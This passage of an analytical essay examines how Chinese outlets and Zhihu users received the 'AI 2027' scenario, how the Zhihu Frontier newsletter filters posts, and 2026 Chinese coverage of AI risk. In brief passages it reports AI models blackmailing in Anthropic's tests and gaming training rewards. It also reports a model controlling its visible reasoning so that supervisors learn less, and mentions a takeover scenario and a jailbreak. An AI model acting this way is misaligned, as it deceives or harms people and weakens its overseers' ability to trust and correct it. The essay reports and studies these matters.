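Most of this concerns the authors' attitudes. But "AI 2027" also makes predictions about China that could be wrong regardless of those attitudes, including that Chinese spies will steal an American model and that China's AI effort will stay behind America's. Hu criticised the scenario's treatment of American controls on chip exports. If the controls hold China back less than "AI 2027" predicts, OpenBrain would have a smaller lead and therefore less time for a slowdown.

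### The version without China

Less than a day after the scenario appeared, 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, published a long article about it on WeChat. Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news sites, then carried the article. Its timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to an AI called Agent-5 consolidating its power in December 2027, and never mentions China. In the original scenario, the United States and China each cut corners on safety because they fear each other, even though there are signs that the AI is misaligned. Without China, readers of the article had no way of knowing why OpenBrain would keep going despite those signs.

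Zhihu users, by contrast, argued about China more than about anything else. They also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher with alarming forecasts. The survey concluded that people were reading the English original, since the only full Chinese translation it found had 105 views. That is plausible for some of the longer answers, but commenters could also have learned how the scenario portrays China from other answers in the thread.

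The compilers also suggested that censorship could be a sign of how seriously the Chinese government takes AGI. The scenario's website could be reached in China without special software, even though it describes coup plots and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers. If officials came to see AGI as a security priority, the compilers expected them to block foreign forecasts more consistently, control discussion more tightly and publish an official position. If such forecasts kept circulating, AGI might not yet be a priority.

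The idea is reasonable, but the survey is too small to test it. It covers nine items from 4 to 6 April, and only four leave out the rivalry with America. The first is the article by 新智元. The second, a small website, repeated that article's mistake of giving the 71-page report 76 pages, so it may also have copied the omission. The third is a subtitled video of the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview. It lacks the section on China, but also the one on whether superintelligence could transform science, so the uploader may just have stopped early. The fourth, a blog post on Tencent News, kept the line about China waking up to AI in 2026 and joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule. That leaves the 新智元 article as the only clear case of somebody removing China, and the compilers warned against reading too much into it.

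There is some evidence that writers were being careful. One blogger covered the race in detail but called China 东大, roughly "Big East", a term that can help a post avoid keyword filters but is also ordinary internet slang.

The compilers offered two explanations for the lack of official censorship. Beijing may not care much about AGI yet, or censors may have ignored the website because hardly anybody was reading it and they mostly worry about posts that could mobilise crowds. If the second explanation is right, the lack of censorship doesn't show whether Beijing cares about AGI.

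The Zhihu thread is a better test because people did read it. It had about 184 times as many views as the more popular of the survey's two videos, and it covered chip controls, Taiwan and the AI race. According to the survey, Zhihu had locked the thread by 7 April because it had made the site's trending posts, but the answers were still readable. The survey describes the thread as "more honest, unfiltered", which is an overstatement because Zhihu has moderators and nobody outside knows what they removed. But there was evidently no general ban on discussing *AI 2027* that April. Comparing how the same outlets handle foreign reports on other subjects would help to show whether AGI gets special treatment.

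### The forecast comes back to 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues have revised their dates several times since. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can take over all of a leading company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecast dates had moved only slightly earlier.

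On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This means AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The forecast was a large change from August, when even Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

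Their main evidence was an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. In their reconstruction of *AI 2027*, this happens in about April 2027, five months later than in reality. Under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

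The 1.7 is uncertain. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reported that METR's estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the speed-up from AI would range from about 1.1 to 2.5. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders can see a graph supporting the 1.9, but they largely have to trust METR's judgment about the 80%.

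Arima Kana's cautious respect for Kokotajlo has held up better than the dismissals, although the superhuman AI researcher has not yet appeared. Zhang's objection still stands, because the new forecast explicitly assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and whether anyone does is a political question. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that letting a misaligned one develop its own successors would be extremely dangerous.

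They also warn that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman researcher, and perhaps the model. This picture of China has changed little from the one commenters objected to in 2025. 新智元's report on the revision explains METR's numbers and Anthropic's deletions in detail but again leaves out China. This omission is weaker evidence of self-censorship than the first, because China was central to the plot in 2025, whereas the warning about theft is a small part of a long post about measuring progress.

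## Zhihu posts in English and the risk debate of 2026

English readers can follow part of Zhihu's AI discussion through Zhihu Frontier, an X account and newsletter that selects posts from the site and condenses them into English. *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6* (27 April 2026), one of its issues, describes Zhihu Frontier as "your window into the hottest AI convos from China's knowledge platform." The name and slogan suggest that Zhihu runs it, but nobody signs the issues as owner or editor. The oldest newsletter in the archive dates from 11 January 2026, and the X account may be older.

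The newsletter seems to have few active readers. Zhihu Frontier put out twelve issues in sixteen weeks, with a long break around Chinese New Year, and none has more than two reactions on its archive page. Its posts on X circulate more widely. On 6 and 7 May, backlist, a site that scores and ranks links, picked up two of them about the engineering of DeepSeek V4. One explained how the model keeps track of the position of each word, and the other how it divides its work among many chips. Both entries credit Zhihu Frontier's account but not whoever wrote the original analysis. At least one daily digest of AI news also tags the account regularly, including in its edition on Moonshot's Kimi K3, though readers can't tell from a tag which claims came from Zhihu.

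Individuals and newsletters also brought Zhihu posts to English readers. ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter about Chinese technology, passed on the Zhihu answer in which Shaowei Liu explained the design of Kimi K2, and told its readers that the Kimi team was very active on the site. Zhihu is one of several sources for people who explain Chinese AI to foreigners. ChinaTalk also draws on WeChat, and *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, which it published, recommends accounts there to anyone who wants to follow Chinese AI.

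DeepSeek's chatbot may become another route for Zhihu posts to reach readers. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek能拯救知乎吗？* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 Zhihu and DeepSeek agreed that whenever the chatbot cites a Zhihu post, it will show the title, a summary, the writer's details and a link to the original. That would give Zhihu's writers more credit than backlist did, if readers look at the citation.

### One tester, two models

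The April newsletter covers seven Zhihu questions and quotes eight users. Its verdicts on both of that week's big Chinese releases come from one of them, toyama nao, who tests new models on a private set of tasks. An unnamed Zhihu Frontier editor condensed the answers and linked to the Chinese originals. The figures below are toyama nao's, taken from those summaries.

DeepSeek V4 comes in two sizes. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion, according to the blogger Chunhao Zhang's summary of DeepSeek's paper. Both can process a million tokens at once. To reduce the computation and memory this takes, V4 compresses its record of earlier text. Some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and use only the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries, which would be about 7,800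 for a million tokens. At that length, V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for earlier text that DeepSeek's previous model needed.

V4 Pro became the top Chinese model for coding on toyama nao's tasks. At its "max" setting it consistently beat the previous leader, GLM-5.1 from the Beijing company Zhipu, and came much closer to Anthropic's Claude Opus. At the lower "high" setting it reliably completed four full engineering tasks. It reasoned first, wrote the code in one pass, then tested it, which avoided many small errors. "Max" produced about as much text as "high" but took longer because it called outside tools and read files up to 60% more often. Flash matched Pro at "high" on easy and medium one-shot tasks, but its results ranged from unusable to perfect depending on the prompt.

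V4 Pro handled long texts well, though its attention occasionally drifted. Outside testers can't switch off the compression to find out whether it caused the drift.

Kimi K2.6 reasoned much better than its predecessor and took back first place among Chinese models from ByteDance's Seed. Its cost per unit rose 29%, from 21 to 27, which Zhihu Frontier calls modest without saying what the unit is.

K2.6's answers were also often too long for the test. With reasoning off, the limit was 15,000 tokens, but K2.6 often wrote 20,000 to 30,000 on complex tasks. With reasoning on, some answers exceeded the limit of 80,000. toyama nao could not fully evaluate these answers, which partly explains K2.6's low median scores. Suppose five answers deserve 90, 85, 80, 60 and 50, for a median of 80. If the best two exceed the limit and score zero, the median falls to 50. Penalizing long answers is fair for users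 who pay by the token, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the model reasons.

A private benchmark has an advantage over a public one because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, deliberately or by accident. A tester who gives every new model the same tasks can also notice changes that a company's launch post leaves out, such as Flash's unreliability.

But four engineering tasks are a small sample. The newsletter doesn't give the number of times V4 Pro attempted each one. With one attempt per task, a model that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all four 41% of the time, and a model that succeeds half the time would do so about 6% of the time. Readers also can't inspect the tasks, which may not resemble their own work. toyama nao's results are good evidence of how these models behaved for one experienced user that week, but weak evidence for the national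 ranking Zhihu Frontier drew from them when it wrote of a "domestic coding benchmark crown".

The April rankings are also out of date and would be little help to a reader choosing a model in December. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) described as a leap for open-source AI, and Zhipu has since moved on to GLM-5.3. DeepSeek has kept developing V4 and added image input to Flash.

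No known record links toyama nao's V4 answer to a discussion on X. The answer reached the newsletter, but nobody is known to have picked it up, although other Zhihu Frontier posts about V4 reached backlist.

### Has anyone still got a moat?

In the same issue, dreaaim made a broader argument while answering a question about a preview of Hy3, Tencent's new model. dreaaim thought that foundation models, the large general models on which companies build products, no longer had strong technological "moats", or advantages that competitors can't easily copy. dreaaim wondered what was holding back the remaining laggards if even Tencent could catch up so quickly.

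According to dreaaim, DeepSeek's methods of early 2025 started the convergence. Alibaba's Qwen dominated at first, then Zhipu and MiniMax became competitive again, ByteDance joined in aggressively, and now Tencent had joined too. dreaaim wrote that users would benefit in the short term from faster improvements and lower prices. toyama nao's results in the same week's newsletter are consistent with this account, since Seed lost its lead in reasoning and GLM-5.1 lost its lead in coding.

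All these companies are Chinese, however, and several publish their methods and models, which makes it easier for competitors to catch up. At a summit in Beijing in January, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that China's gap with the United States might still be widening, because American models were mostly closed and Chinese open-source successes could give a false impression. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated the discussion from a transcript by 赛博禅心, a WeChat account.

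Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, gave a reason at the same event. He said American companies might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power and spent much of it on next-generation research, while Qwen used most of its own to meet delivery commitments. If that is right, computing power can keep a leader ahead even when everyone knows the methods. Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, added that Chinese teams could reproduce an approach within months once someone had proved it worked, but were reluctant to bet on unproven ones.

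dreaaim's argument therefore holds up better for followers than for leaders. Tencent's progress suggests that a rich company with experienced researchers can join the leading Chinese group quickly. A small start-up without the money might not manage it, and none of this shows that the group can overtake the American laboratories.

### What a digest leaves out

Zhihu Frontier mostly omits the rival answers that a reader would see on Zhihu. For five of the seven questions in the April newsletter, it linked to and quoted only one answer. Readers don't learn whether anyone below toyama nao's answer disputed the V4 results, or how many votes dreaaim's answer had.

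Selecting posts can also obscure when they were written. The newsletter follows its item on V4's release with an answer by the user 尙禾 about moving AI away from Nvidia's software. That answer describes V4 as delayed for months, so 尙禾 must have written it before the release. On Zhihu a reader could check the date, but in the newsletter the two answers look like comments on the same situation.

The twelve headlines from January to April are about models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), robots, chips and business. Only one, on 13 April, raises an explicit safety concern, about a way of getting round the restrictions on Google's Gemma 4 (a "jailbreak"). The headlines alone don't show that Zhihu users rarely discuss AI risk.

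The headlines can't support that conclusion. They are incomplete, since the one for 27 April names two of that issue's seven subjects. More importantly, the number of risk items depends both on how often users discuss risk and on how often the editor picks those discussions. Suppose one AI thread in ten is about risk, but the editor is a tenth as likely to choose a risk thread as a thread on another subject. The newsletter would then have almost the same share of risk items as one by an impartial editor on a site where one thread in a hundred is about risk.

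Zhihu has a commercial reason to prefer engineering. On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Zhihu said that professional AI content had grown by more than 30% in a year, and boasted of a dispute between MiniMax and Moonshot about how models can handle long texts more efficiently. An AI agent called Victor delivered these remarks for the chief executive. The company's list of popular AI subjects ranged from technical analysis to career development but did not include risk. If Zhihu does run Zhihu Frontier, its editors may well have similar preferences.

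The "AI 2027" thread shows that a question about catastrophe can attract a large audience on Zhihu. It appeared nine months before the oldest newsletter, so nobody can check whether Zhihu Frontier would have chosen it. A better test would be to list every question posted under Zhihu's AI topics in a given month, count those about risk, and compare their share with the share in the newsletter.

### Claude and the wrong kind of story

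A Zhihu column article on alignment from about May 2026 discusses harmful stories in training data and Anthropic's model Claude. The worry is that an LLM learns from fiction in which AI systems turn on their makers, and then behaves like those characters in similar situations.

The timing suggests a connection with *Teaching Claude Why*, research that Anthropic published on 8 May. Chunhao Zhang posted an annotated Chinese translation on a personal blog the next day. Anthropic compared training on "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Three million tokens of the advice conversations improved the model's behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of honeypots.

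That result is encouraging because giving advice is unlike the tests. A model that behaves better after practising advice has probably learned something more general than how to recognise honeypots, which may be all that training on honeypots teaches. Anthropic also found that explaining why an action was right worked better than only demonstrating it, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

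Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fiction about well-behaved AI, and the model's blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%. This supports the idea that training text about AI affects how a model acts. It doesn't prove that harmful stories caused the blackmail, because good examples could help whatever the cause. The result also doesn't separate the effect of the fiction from that of the documents.

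Anthropic was trying to fix a model's motives by changing its training data, so its work fits both the broad and the engineering sense of alignment. The Zhihu article is a column, so it shows only that someone on the site was writing about the subject, not that users were debating it.

### Self-improvement and frightened employees

There is no confirmed Zhihu thread from 2026 on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Other Chinese outlets covered it at length. In September, the financial outlet 华尔街见闻 and the technology publication Founder Park each published an article presenting the same American podcast, in which Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, and all three now work at smaller AI companies. Like the alignment translations of earlier years, these articles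 presented a foreign debate to Chinese readers.

In *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 都在谈的 RSI，今天走到哪一步了？* (网易, 2026), Founder Park's introduction cites Anthropic's figure that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its products. Writing code is only part of research, though, and Millidge thought people would be needed longest to ask the right questions, because models tended to suggest small steps when asked for research directions. Schulman expected people's last job to be deciding what they actually want, and also considers this the first part of alignment.

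O'Neill said the disagreement depends on whether progress is cumulative. If it is, each discovery goes into the next model's training and nobody has to make it again. An AI only 0.1% better at research than any person could then run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and progress might accelerate sharply. But if further progress requires abandoning today's methods, even a huge number of copies of today's kind of model may never find the replacement. Patel drew the odd conclusion that an AI might find it easier to improve itself than to be a good legal assistant, because the people and unwritten rules in a law office keep changing.

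Their forecasts differed accordingly. Schulman expected AI to make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, and Millidge agreed, but O'Neill thought it would take five to ten. For AI that beats top human experts at all intellectual work, Schulman gave three to four years, Millidge about five and O'Neill again five to ten. These figures come from *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (2026), a 华尔街见闻 article on 网易. Its opening omits the main disagreement by saying that all three found a tenfold gain within two years credible, which contradicts the forecast it later gives for O'Neill.

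In late November, 钛媒体's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026) retold for Chinese readers a press report based on interviews with more than 20 insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted training to stop. Again, there is no confirmed Zhihu thread about this, but that is poor evidence that users ignored such prominent news.

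The article uses 对齐 (alignment) in the broad sense. It compares a model that earns high scores in training without doing what its developers intended to a student who steals the exam paper because studying takes too much effort. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra controlled its visible reasoning as instructed in 60.9% of tests, compared with 16.1% for an earlier OpenAI model, which makes that reasoning less useful to supervisors.

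One proposed compromise was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer them only through products. The article likens this to selling a vegetable-cutting machine with the knife sealed inside. Several insiders objected that using such models internally was already dangerous. A company that publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot did with K3, also could not adopt this compromise. In August, *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, discussed the safety of open models.

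### Researchers who speak for themselves

Chinese researchers increasingly explain their work to foreigners directly. In *Chinese AI Researchers Are Finding Their Voice on X*, Zeyi Yang (2026) reported for Wired that about 30 X accounts belonged to people who said they worked at Moonshot, including two of its founders. Employees of MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek post there too. Meng Fanqing, a former Moonshot intern who now runs a start-up, began posting actively in mid-2025, after DeepSeek's R1 drew the world's attention to Chinese AI.

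Before that, according to the analyst Tiezhen Wang, influential researchers had been translating Chinese AI blogs into English. Su Jianlin, one of the writers in demand, now works for Moonshot and has an X account, so foreign engineers who doubt one of his claims can ask him about it directly.

Some of these researchers are scathing about Zhihu. An anonymous researcher at Moonshot told Yang that when the company published a paper in March, almost everyone on Zhihu and the social app Xiaohongshu talked about the authors' ages and parents, because one author was 17, while foreign readers discussed the technical details. The researcher may be exaggerating. Zhihu Frontier's headlines that month included Kimi and "attention infra breakthroughs", so somebody on Zhihu had probably written about the engineering. But if the complaint is even partly right, Zhihu Frontier makes the site look more serious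 than it is by leaving out the gossip.

An engineer at a large Chinese technology company, identified only as H, made a related complaint in Afra's *Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview. H had deleted Zhihu after ChatGPT appeared, because the site seemed full of recycled opinions, and had turned to LessWrong. H still considered Zhihu the only real venue in China for public technical discussion, but preferred X because people there contradict even famous scientists. Afra, the interviewer, thought Zhihu rewarded confidence more than accuracy.

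X has its own biases. Meng told Yang that AI companies and their staff now needed personal brands, and Wang had advised Moonshot in 2025 to put its researchers forward on social media. Company staff know their models better than a Zhihu amateur does, but have more reason to praise them. X is also blocked in mainland China, so students and hobbyists who might object on Zhihu are much less likely to see the post.
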